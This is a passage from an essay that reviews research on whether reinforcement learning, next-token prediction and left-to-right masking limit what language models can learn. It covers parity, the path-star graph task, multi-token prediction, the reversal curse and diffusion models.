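This result weakens premise 3 more than the scratchpad results do, because the trained transformer answers in one pass and nobody wrote out any steps. It also fits Millidge's second condition for scaling, an almost endless supply of patterns from easy to hard. A critic would have to argue that natural data lack easier versions of some important ability.

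### Can training discover the steps?

Critics of the scratchpad results make the good point that someone has to supply the steps. Anyone who can write out the running totals could write a parity program instead. This kind of training data doesn't exist for an ability that nobody can break into steps.

Sometimes the training data already contains worked steps, but they are rare. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on 50-bit parity. A quarter of the examples showed the running total, and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training on about 10 million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always chose the most probable next token.

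The models had learned the method. When they chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, they wrote out a correct running total about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. But when they always chose the most probable token, they guessed. A long answer begins with the first running total, and half of the one-token guesses happen to be that same token. If p is the share of long answers, continuing after that token is more probable than stopping only when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, or when p is more than a third.

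Reinforcement learning changed this quickly. In its simplest form, the model makes many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and the model trains on its own correct attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts at parity, 250 are long and correct, and the other 750 are guesses, of which 375 are correct by luck. Long answers make up 250 of the 625 correct ones, or 40%, which is already more than a third. The odds of a long answer double with each round. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after the models trained on comparatively few attempts.

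For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works efficiently unless the worked examples are exponentially rare. Even if only one example in a million showed the steps, about 20 doublings would raise the share of long answers to half, as long as the model had learned from those examples and produced enough long answers to start the process. Someone who tested only the model's most probable answers before reinforcement learning would have concluded that it couldn't do parity.

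### When no attempt succeeds

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to amplify. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the starting model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

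Rare successes can be nearly as bad as none. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If only one in a billion succeeds, training will probably never produce a success.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their starting model never solved. They found no benefit from methods that give more frequent rewards, encourage varied attempts, or identify more precisely which parts of an attempt deserve credit, but adding easier problems helped without any change to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

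*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proved that easy examples can be necessary even when half the attempts succeed. In the paper's task, arrows link points into two separate chains, and a one-layer transformer starts somewhere on one of them. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward if it started on that chain.

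When an untrained model starts far from the end of a chain, it almost always jumps between the two chains along the way and is then equally likely to finish on either one. The reward therefore gives almost no information about whether any particular step was good. Without easy examples, the model's behaviour barely changes even over an exponentially long training run. If a fixed share of the examples start near the end of a chain, some attempts reach the end directly, and the model learns to follow the arrows one at a time, which lets it follow chains from any starting point. The training time then grows only as the square of the chain's length.

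The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for following arrows forwards over backwards. This helps explain why the result doesn't contradict the failure of agnostic scratchpads, where the transformer starts from random weights. Reinforcement learning can discover a procedure nobody demonstrated, but here the model starts with that preference and has easy problems to practise on.

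Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding correct final answers in the required format, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. When trained only on problems of that difficulty, the model got 52.9% right. With a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, it got 96.2%. With a mixture that stopped at 10, it still got 91.6% of the difficulty-15 problems right.

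### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the second view. The study used 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

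They then let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so reinforcement learning seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the model tries. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues review found that original models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts.

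But the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% means the original model got help about 250 times per answer. A weak chess player could also win many games if a grandmaster chose the critical moves, and we wouldn't say that the weak player already had the ability.

Counting attempts has a similar problem. If the original model would solve a problem once in a billion attempts, it can produce the solution only in the sense that random typing eventually would too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the small steps within them. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution in about one of every 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution in about 60% of attempts.

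Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine separate skills it already had, and the trained model still outperformed the starting model at up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead memorised combined examples, it matched the trained model by 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could handle more numbers and build solutions with structures they had not seen in training.

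By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that separate skills weren't enough. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped a lot if the model had already seen two-part examples, and not at all if it hadn't. Perhaps the model without those examples almost never completed all the parts of a problem, leaving almost nothing to reward.

New strategies are even harder for models to learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models better at the kinds of mathematics problem they trained on, but in most settings their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different approach. Those models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable systems. Still, it suggests that premise 3 is most plausible for an ability that the model never shows by chance, that its training data don't demonstrate, and that no easier problem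 leads up to.

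## Does predicting the next token hide what a model needs to learn?

Reinforcement learning gets stuck when no attempt succeeds. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because every token in a text is a target. But its critics argue that small errors build up when a model generates text, and that the correct earlier tokens it sees during training make most targets so easy that it never learns to predict the few that need planning. Premise 3 depends mainly on the second argument.

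### Do errors build up as a model writes?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued in lectures that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, express the argument as a formula. If a model has a probability ε of getting each token wrong when all the earlier ones are right, then

chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right ≈ (1 − ε)ᴸ

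With an ε of 0.01, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of being entirely right, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of being wrong, which is doubtful. Suppose one answer in twenty contains 40 wrong tokens out of 200 and the others contain none. The overall error rate is still 1%, but 95% of the answers are entirely right. The formula also assumes that only one answer is correct and that a wrong token can't be repaired later, but most questions have many good answers, and a model can correct its mistakes. On the other hand, one mistake can make the next more likely, because teacher forcing never trains a model to continue from its own mistakes.

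Even if the formula is right, it assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. With such a predictor, a program that checked the output and backtracked after errors might recover a good answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether training can fail to produce a good predictor.

### A graph with five arms

They tested this with a task called path-star. Several arms of equal length lead outwards from a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Here is a graph with five arms:

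- 50 → 12 → 71 → 8 → 33
- 50 → 64 → 5 → 90 → 27
- 50 → 39 → 18 → 46 → 2
- 50 → 81 → 23 → 7 → 58
- 50 → 15 → 66 → 94 → 41

The model's input lists the 20 arrows in random order, followed by the start (50) and the goal (say, 2). The right answer is 50, 39, 18, 46, 2. A person can find it by working backwards, since only one arrow leads to 2, only one leads to 46, and so on.

With teacher forcing, though, the model sees the correct earlier nodes each time it predicts the next one:

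| Node to predict | Answer so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 50 | Trace the arm back from 2 |
| 18 | 50, 39 | Find the arrow that starts at 39 |
| 46 | 50, 39, 18 | Find the arrow that starts at 18 |
| 2 | 50, 39, 18, 46 | Find the arrow that starts at 46 |

Only choosing the first node requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup that finds the remaining nodes the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. A model that has learned only this shortcut predicts, on average, 80% of the four nodes correctly under teacher forcing. When it generates the path on its own, it picks an arm at random and is right one time in five.

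Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent design without attention, on 200,000 graphs for each shape they tested. These are their results on new graphs with five arms of this length:

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Answers reversed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
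| Earlier answer nodes hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

Mamba's failure suggests that attention isn't the cause. The models had learned to follow arrows. When started down a random arm, they followed it to the end at least 99.5% of the time. Accumulated errors weren't the cause either, because the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes when it was given the right first choice.

Reversing the answers helped because each node then follows from the one before it by a single lookup. But whoever prepares the data has to know that the task is easier backwards.

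The other repair replaces the earlier answer nodes with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first. Finding the node just before the goal takes one lookup, and a network that can do this internally needs only one more lookup to find the node before that. This repair was less reliable. It usually made the task too hard for the small models to fit even their training data, and GPT-2 Large failed with 20-node paths or 20 arms.

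Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program wrapped around the ordinary model could fix it, since the model never learned the plan. That isn't quite right for this graph, because a program could start the model down each arm in turn and check where it ends, which would take at most five attempts. But the program would then be doing the search, which quickly becomes impractical, since ten successive five-way choices give almost 10 million paths.

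### Why is one choice so hard to learn?

To get from the goal, 2, back to the first choice, 39, the network needs three lookups in a row. If any of them is wrong, the result is useless. Suppose the network could learn any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the 1,000 combinations would be right, and a combination with two correct operations might do no better than one with none. A path of 20 nodes needs 18 lookups, which gives 10¹⁸ combinations. As Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, this estimate is too pessimistic if the network tends to repeat the same operation, because then there are only ten possibilities.

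Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right first choice is at least as hard as learning full parity. How hard parity is to learn depends on the network and its starting weights, so the proof doesn't mean that every network must fail.

The shortcut indirectly keeps the model from learning the first choice. The model could have learned to trace an arm by predicting the later nodes, but the shortcut lets it predict them without learning to do so. When Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the shortcut by training GPT-2 Large to predict only the node for that choice, it still got just 18.9% right with five arms.

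### The best predictor and the route to it

Millidge defends next-token prediction by arguing that the expected loss is lowest only when every probability is right. This is true of path-star, where guessing raises the loss. A perfect predictor gives node 39 a probability of 1 and has a loss of zero. A model that guesses among the five arms has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that node and an average loss of 0.40 over the four nodes.

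But the defence applies to the best possible predictor, and the criticism is about whether gradient descent finds it. Once a model has learned the shortcut, small changes to its weights barely improve the first choice, so gradient descent does little to correct it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation, because the next-token objective fails on path-star even with plenty of data. The penalty for guessing can also be very small in a long text. If one token in 1,000 requires a five-way choice like this, guessing it raises the average loss by only 0.0016 nats.

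Multi-token prediction helps separate the two issues. It trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position, usually with a separate output layer for each. Its loss is also lowest when all the probabilities are right, and the best probabilities for the next token are the same as in next-token prediction. So if the choice of objective changes what the model learns, the reason must be how training proceeds.

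*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on graphs with two arms of five nodes each. A transformer with 16 million parameters stayed at 50% accuracy when trained with next-token prediction, however much data it received. Training it to predict one extra token raised its accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. All the models generated their answers one token at a time.

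Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a path that runs from a start node through a middle node to a goal. At the start node, the extra output has to predict the goal, which is already in the prompt. The first layer can learn this by attending to the goal and copying it. The second layer then only has to find the arrow that leads to the goal, and the node where that arrow starts is the correct next token. With next-token prediction, the first layer gets no separate signal to attend to the goal, so the two layers have to learn their parts together. Huang and colleagues proved that multi-token training produces this backward search in a simplified two-layer transformer, and they saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

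They also trained models on trees where the path branches at every step, so looking up the next arrow never gives the answer. Next-token prediction improved with more data and larger models on this task, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. Blocking the shortcut is therefore not the only benefit of multi-token prediction.

The gain varied with the problem. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On Countdown, where it has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

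### Small changes that make ordinary training work

Path-star also becomes learnable with ordinary next-token training if the examples change slightly. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small decoder-only transformers on a constant supply of new graphs, so they couldn't succeed by memorising old ones. They still failed on the original task, even with only nine nodes. But some runs succeeded after any one of these changes:

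- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training
- asking for a node anywhere along the arm, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on stars.

In the five-arm graph, for example, a training question might ask for the path to node 18 instead of node 2, so that finding the first choice takes one lookup instead of three. The model can learn this easier case and build on it, much as Wang and colleagues' transformer learned long chains from a mixture that included short ones. The model can still use the shortcut for the other nodes, so training doesn't have to block it. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by breaking the problem into smaller parts.

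Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the difficulty lies more in tracing an arm than in planning. The model had to start by writing the first and last node of every arm, in sorted order. It therefore didn't have to plan which arm to choose, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models learned which nodes began and ended the arms but usually couldn't match each arm's first node to its last.

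The layout of the prompt also affects whether training succeeds. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) put the question before the graph and kept each arm's arrows together and in order. With this layout, all 11 ordinary training runs succeeded at each size from two to five arms, but none did when the arrows were in random order. These successes are weak evidence of planning, because a model can find the first node of an ordered arm by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal.

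None of the changes in the 2025 experiments worked reliably on larger graphs. Success also depended on training details. With a fixed set of graphs and the original prompt layout, asking for nodes along the arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs, which may explain why Hu and colleagues found that a similar change didn't help.

Still, these results make it harder to generalise from path-star to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write a plausible resolution from the backstory already given, but not to plan a backstory that the resolution will need. But novels also contain many small setups that are resolved within a page or two, which could give the model easier examples to learn from. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that their conjecture is difficult to test and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

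### Good weights that direct training misses

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, deliberately left out the easier examples. They trained each model on arms of a single length and asked it only for the first node. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, which is a lenient standard.

| Model | Longest arm solved (nodes after the start) |
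|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

Each arm in the five-arm graph above has four nodes after the start, so the small transformer's failure at four agrees with the 2024 results. The largest fine-tuned models could learn arms of that length. Xu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so it had to answer in one pass. They couldn't fine-tune it, so its score may understate what training could achieve.

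No model trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes beat guessing, but some models trained on shorter arms beat guessing on arms of up to eight nodes. The same network therefore had weights that beat guessing on the longer arms, but training directly on those arms did not find them.

The evidence from the small transformer is even clearer. Xu and colleagues taught it to write out the backward search, then gradually removed the written steps. It learned to solve two-arm graphs with six nodes per arm perfectly in a single pass, with arms twice as long as it could learn to handle directly.

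This evidence supports premise 3, at least for training on one difficulty with only final answers. It also gives some support to premise 4, since going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two nodes. But some other ways of gaining the ability work very well. When the models could write out the backward search, they solved arms of 20 nodes after 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems learned to search at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

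### Training on more of the future

Hu and colleagues' belief state transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a text forwards and another that reads the end backwards. Given both parts, the model learns to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. A text of 100 tokens gives almost 5,000 pairs of beginnings and ends to train on. Generating text requires only the forward encoder and a fixed input in place of the end.

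The new model solved all three types of graph tested, including graphs with five arms of five nodes each and graphs with two arms of 20. Ordinary next-token prediction did no better than choosing an arm at random, even with at least as much computation. Removing either the backward encoder or the objective of predicting the previous token also reduced the new model to chance.

If an ideal model is trained to predict backwards as well, its forward encoder's output must contain everything needed to generate the rest of the text. This is because the model can use that output, with no ending supplied, to predict the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the current position. Hu and colleagues prove that neither perfect next-token prediction nor perfect multi-token prediction with separate outputs guarantees this. Their experiments with natural language used only short children's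 stories, so they don't show that the design would improve a large language model.

These objectives may also make a model's internal states less useful for predicting the very next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested how well simple linear predictors could recover upcoming tokens from trained models' internal states. The predictors did consistently worse on the very next token when they used states from the belief state transformer or from two kinds of multi-token model.

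Researchers can also change the training text while keeping the objective and architecture. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied some later tokens to an earlier position, between special markers. In the five-arm graph, the answer might show 18 and 46 between the markers before giving the path 50, 39, 18, 46, 2. The copied tokens never include 39, the difficult first choice.

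Fine-tuning pretrained models on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples raised accuracy from 20% to 100% with five arms and from 5% to 100% with 20 arms, even when the models wrote only the ordinary path. With two longer arms of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed near 50% unless the model first wrote a later part of the path itself, which raised accuracy to 91%.

This is strong evidence against blaming the next-token objective alone, because the researchers' only change besides the training text was not scoring the model on where the opening marker appears. But they knew where the difficult choice was and put the extra information there. In ordinary text, someone would have to find the difficult choices or insert future text at random and hope it helped.

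### Multi-token prediction in large language models

If next-token prediction hides many important abilities in ordinary text, multi-token prediction should produce large and lasting gains. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested it in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) on models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters. For each layer they added to predict extra tokens, they removed one from the shared part of the model to keep the total size equal.

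The smaller models did worse with multi-token prediction, but the larger ones did better at programming. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on one programming test, HumanEval, and 17% more on another, MBPP. For models with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt were:

| Training data | Objective | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
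| 200 billion tokens | Next token | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| 200 billion tokens | Next 4 tokens | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| 1 trillion tokens, with repeats | Next token | 40.7% | 31.7% |
| 1 trillion tokens, with repeats | Next 4 tokens | 43.1% | 31.6% |
| 314 billion bytes | Next byte | 19.3% | 18.1% |
| 314 billion bytes | Next 8 bytes | 32.3% | 21.8% |

The gain on MBPP was largest for models that read single bytes, which in English text are usually single characters. This fits the criticism, because the next character is often obvious from the first part of a word, and a model trained to predict eight characters has to learn to predict more than the easy ones.

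With ordinary tokens, the gains were smaller and shrank with more training. On multiple-choice language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the results slightly worse. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion. In a separate experiment, predicting two tokens helped very small models learn to repeat a name from earlier in a story, but the advantage disappeared at around 100 million parameters. Multi-token prediction seems to help models learn some things sooner, but there is little evidence here that next-token prediction prevents large models from learning them.

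The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of multi-token prediction to train its large language model DeepSeek-V3. The model still learns to predict the next token, and the extra predictions add a second term to the loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × (average loss on the extra tokens)

The number λ sets how much the extra predictions count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives two reasons for adding them: they provide more training signal at each position, and they may help the model prepare for later tokens.

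Speed is another reason to use multi-token prediction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model accepts 80 to 90% of its predictions for the second token, which lets it generate text 1.8 times as fast. A company might therefore adopt the method even if next-token training would eventually produce the same abilities. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also points out that DeepSeek's test of the method's benefits didn't account for the extra training time.

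## Does reading only from left to right make a model weaker?

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict more tokens at each position, but it keeps the causal mask, which hides later tokens from that position. If a model needs information that the mask hides, this design choice could leave today's models without some ability, however well training sets their weights.

### What each position can see

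In a decoder-only transformer, a mask limits each position to its own token and the ones before it. In the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy", the model has only "The bank" to work with at "bank", so it can't tell whether the word means a riverside or a business. At "steep", it has both words and can work out the meaning. The model can use all the text so far when it predicts the next token, and the mask only prevents it from revising what it computed at earlier positions.

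In return, the mask saves a lot of computation. During training, one pass gives a prediction for every token, because no position has access to the token it has to predict. Without the mask, the position for "was" could copy "steep" from the next position. During generation, a new token doesn't change the results at earlier positions, so the computer can store them (in a key-value cache) and calculate only the new position.

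An encoder-decoder uses two networks. The encoder reads the input without a causal mask, and the decoder generates the output from left to right while attending to the encoder's results. A prefix language model does both jobs with one network by removing the mask only for the prompt. A basic masked diffusion model has no causal mask, and it is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides.

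For a training passage of 2,048 tokens, the designs compare roughly as follows:

| Design | What a position sees | Tokens that give a training signal | Generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Itself and earlier tokens | Nearly all 2,048 | One pass per token, reusing stored results |
| Encoder-decoder, split in the middle | Input: the whole input. Output: the input and earlier output | 1,024 | One encoder pass, then one decoder pass per token |
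| Prefix model, split in the middle | The same | 1,024 | One pass per token, reusing stored results |
| Masked diffusion | Every token not blanked out | About 1,024 on average, different ones each time | Several passes over the whole text, with little to reuse |

### Encoder-decoders against decoder-only models

In 2022, Thomas Wang and colleagues compared an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder with a 4.8-billion-parameter decoder-only model, sizes that need similar amounts of computation. The encoder-decoder was clearly better after instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests. The same year, Yi Tay and colleagues introduced UL2, a mixture of several training objectives, and found that a good mixture beat any single objective but was more complicated to implement. Nearly all companies chose decoder-only models anyway. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*,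 Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any weakness found in encoder-decoders.

They trained both designs at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, a public text collection. The decoder-only models predicted every token. The encoder-decoders read the first half of each passage and predicted the second half, so they predicted only 0.8 trillion tokens. Both then went through instruction tuning on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks.

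The researchers measured pretraining by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell as a power of the training computation, with exponents of about 0.2 for both designs on text like the training data. In a simple power law with that exponent, ten times the computation multiplies perplexity by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63. Because the exponents are similar, neither design improves much faster than the other as models grow.

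With equal numbers of parameters, the decoder-only models had lower perplexity but took about twice as much computation to train, because each token passes through all the layers instead of half of them. With equal computation, the two kinds of model had nearly the same perplexity. The best model at a given compute budget was almost always decoder-only, except at the smallest budgets, but its advantage was modest.

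The average scores of the 8-billion-parameter models on 13 tests changed a lot with tuning:

| Model | Before tuning, no examples in the prompt | Before tuning, with examples | After tuning, no examples | After tuning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder-only | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder-only, mask lifted over the prompt during tuning | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

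With tuning, the encoder-decoders went from eleven points behind to slightly ahead, so their low early scores were a poor guide to what they could learn. Zhang and colleagues suspect that decoder-only models did better at first because their pretraining is closer to the format of the test questions. At 2 billion parameters, however, the decoder-only model was ahead on both measures after tuning.

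The table's last row is the best evidence about the mask itself, because the pretrained weights are the same as in the row above. Letting the prompt's tokens attend to one another during tuning raised the score without examples by 2.3 to 6.4 points across all five sizes. With examples in the prompt, the score rose at four of the five. So the mask did weaken these models somewhat, but changing only the tuning recovered the loss.

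Each design was more efficient in some ways. Decoder-only models improved more per training token. The encoder-decoders processed more examples per second in both training and use, and after tuning they gave better answers for the same computation per question. Their performance also fell less on texts far longer than those in training, although they were often worse on texts under 4,000 tokens. The comparison can't show how much of these differences comes from the architecture, because the two designs also had different objectives and different numbers of tokens to predict.

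### Facts that work in only one direction

A more specific complaint about left-to-right training is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns a fact in one order often can't answer a question that needs it in the other. In the standard example, given in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a model may learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the words isn't always a fair test, because the reversed statement may not follow from the original. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. The curse applies to facts stored in the weights, and models are much more flexible with facts in the prompt.

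Suppose that every biography in the training data gives a person's name before the date of birth. Probability theory allows two ways to write the chance of seeing both:

p(name) × p(date | name) = p(date) × p(name | date)

Left-to-right training teaches the two factors on the left. A question like "Who was born on this date?" needs the last factor on the right, which follows from the others by Bayes' rule:

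p(name | date) = p(name) × p(date | name) ÷ (the sum of p(n) × p(date | n) over all names n)

With 10,000 people, the model would have to go through 10,000 birth dates to answer one question. Training doesn't push it to learn a quicker way, because the reversed question never comes up. A model could predict its training text perfectly and still fail to answer that question, unlike in path-star, the graph puzzle where guessing raises the loss.

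Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. Three tokens can be predicted in six orders and ten tokens in about 3.6 million, and a model that is excellent at one order may be bad at the rest. As a remedy, they blanked out a random share of each text, with a new share every time, and trained the network to fill the gaps. On average this trains every order equally. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

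| Test | Direction | Left to right | Left to right, plus texts with tokens reversed | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented key–value pairs | Forward | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Backward | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 invented biographies | Forward | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Backward | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Wikipedia passages | Forward | 14 | – | 11 |
| | Backward | 4.3 | – | 7.9 |

Training on reversed tokens fails because most answers are more than one token long. A model trained this way learns to produce "Barrington Daphne", which doesn't help it write "Daphne Barrington". Reversing the order of whole names works, but someone has to mark where each name begins and ends. Blanking out a fixed 15% of the tokens also did badly, partly because a name can be longer than the blanked-out stretch, so the model always sees part of it.

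All-order training removed the curse on the simplest task but only reduced it on real text, where the models had about 100 million parameters. It was also slow. On the biographies, backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after the model had solved the forward questions. The all-order network was an encoder-decoder, but Kitouni and colleagues got consistent results when they used that architecture for every objective, so the objective seems to matter more than the architecture. The same objective also solved a two-arm path-star task on which left-to-right training reached only 50% accuracy.

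Newer models can still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on new facts, some of them in both directions so that it could learn that the relations were reversible. On facts it had seen only forwards, its accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero.

The researchers partly fixed this without changing the causal mask. They preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, then trained the model to predict the full sentence from left to right as usual. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for nonsense words. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model with no causal mask, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. But when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for, both models scored zero. So even a model that reads in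 both directions has to be trained to produce that name from the rest of the fact.

Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their internal representations of the two were no closer together than one would expect for two different facts, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably identify the reversed pairs. This suggests that the fix teaches the model a second fact rather than improving its understanding of the first.

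For premise 3, the reversal curse is a real case of next-token training leaving out something useful, and it occurs without a worst-case puzzle. It is also one of the easier gaps to fill. Famous facts tend to appear on the web in both orders, and rewriting the training text can supply the missing direction for others. A model that writes out its reasoning can also list candidates and check each one forwards. This is practical for identifying a film star from their mother's name, but hopeless for identifying an unknown person from their birthday. Gemma-3 4B is far smaller than the strongest models, so its failure is weak evidence of how often they have the problem.

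### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models take all-order training furthest. For each training text, the procedure picks a number r between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability r. The network might be given "The ___ was steep ___ muddy" and have to predict "bank" and "and". The loss on the blanked tokens is usually divided by r, so that lightly blanked texts count as much as heavily blanked ones. This is essentially the objective that Kitouni and colleagues used to counter the reversal curse.

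To generate text, the model starts with only blanks, fills in the ones it predicts with the most confidence, and repeats. It can fill several at once, which makes it fast. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

Learning every order is expensive. An earlier and widely cited study put the cost at 16 times the training computation of a left-to-right model with the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, checked that figure with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters, the largest comparison of this kind so far:

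| Diffusion model | Training computation, relative to left-to-right |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring | 17.8 times |
| The same models, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, encoder-decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16 tokens, encoder-decoder | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, encoder-decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, encoder-decoder | 3.0 times |

The older scoring averages over random orders, which a diffusion model never uses when it generates text, and it gives only an upper limit on the loss. Exact scoring follows the order set by the model's confidence. The models are the same in the first two rows, so about a third of the reported disadvantage came from the scoring method.

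The other reductions in computation come mostly from restricting the order in which a model can generate text. A block diffusion model writes its blocks from left to right and fills in blanks only inside the current block. With blocks of one token, it would simply predict the next token. The extra computation falls steadily as the blocks shrink, and Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. The models ranked in much the same order on eight standard tests as they did on loss, so the extra computation doesn't obviously provide a benefit that the losses miss.

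*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why diffusion models need more compute to train than left-to-right models. A left-to-right model predicts tokens in a single order and can specialise in it. It also gets a training signal from every token in the text, while a diffusion model learns only from predicting the tokens that are masked.

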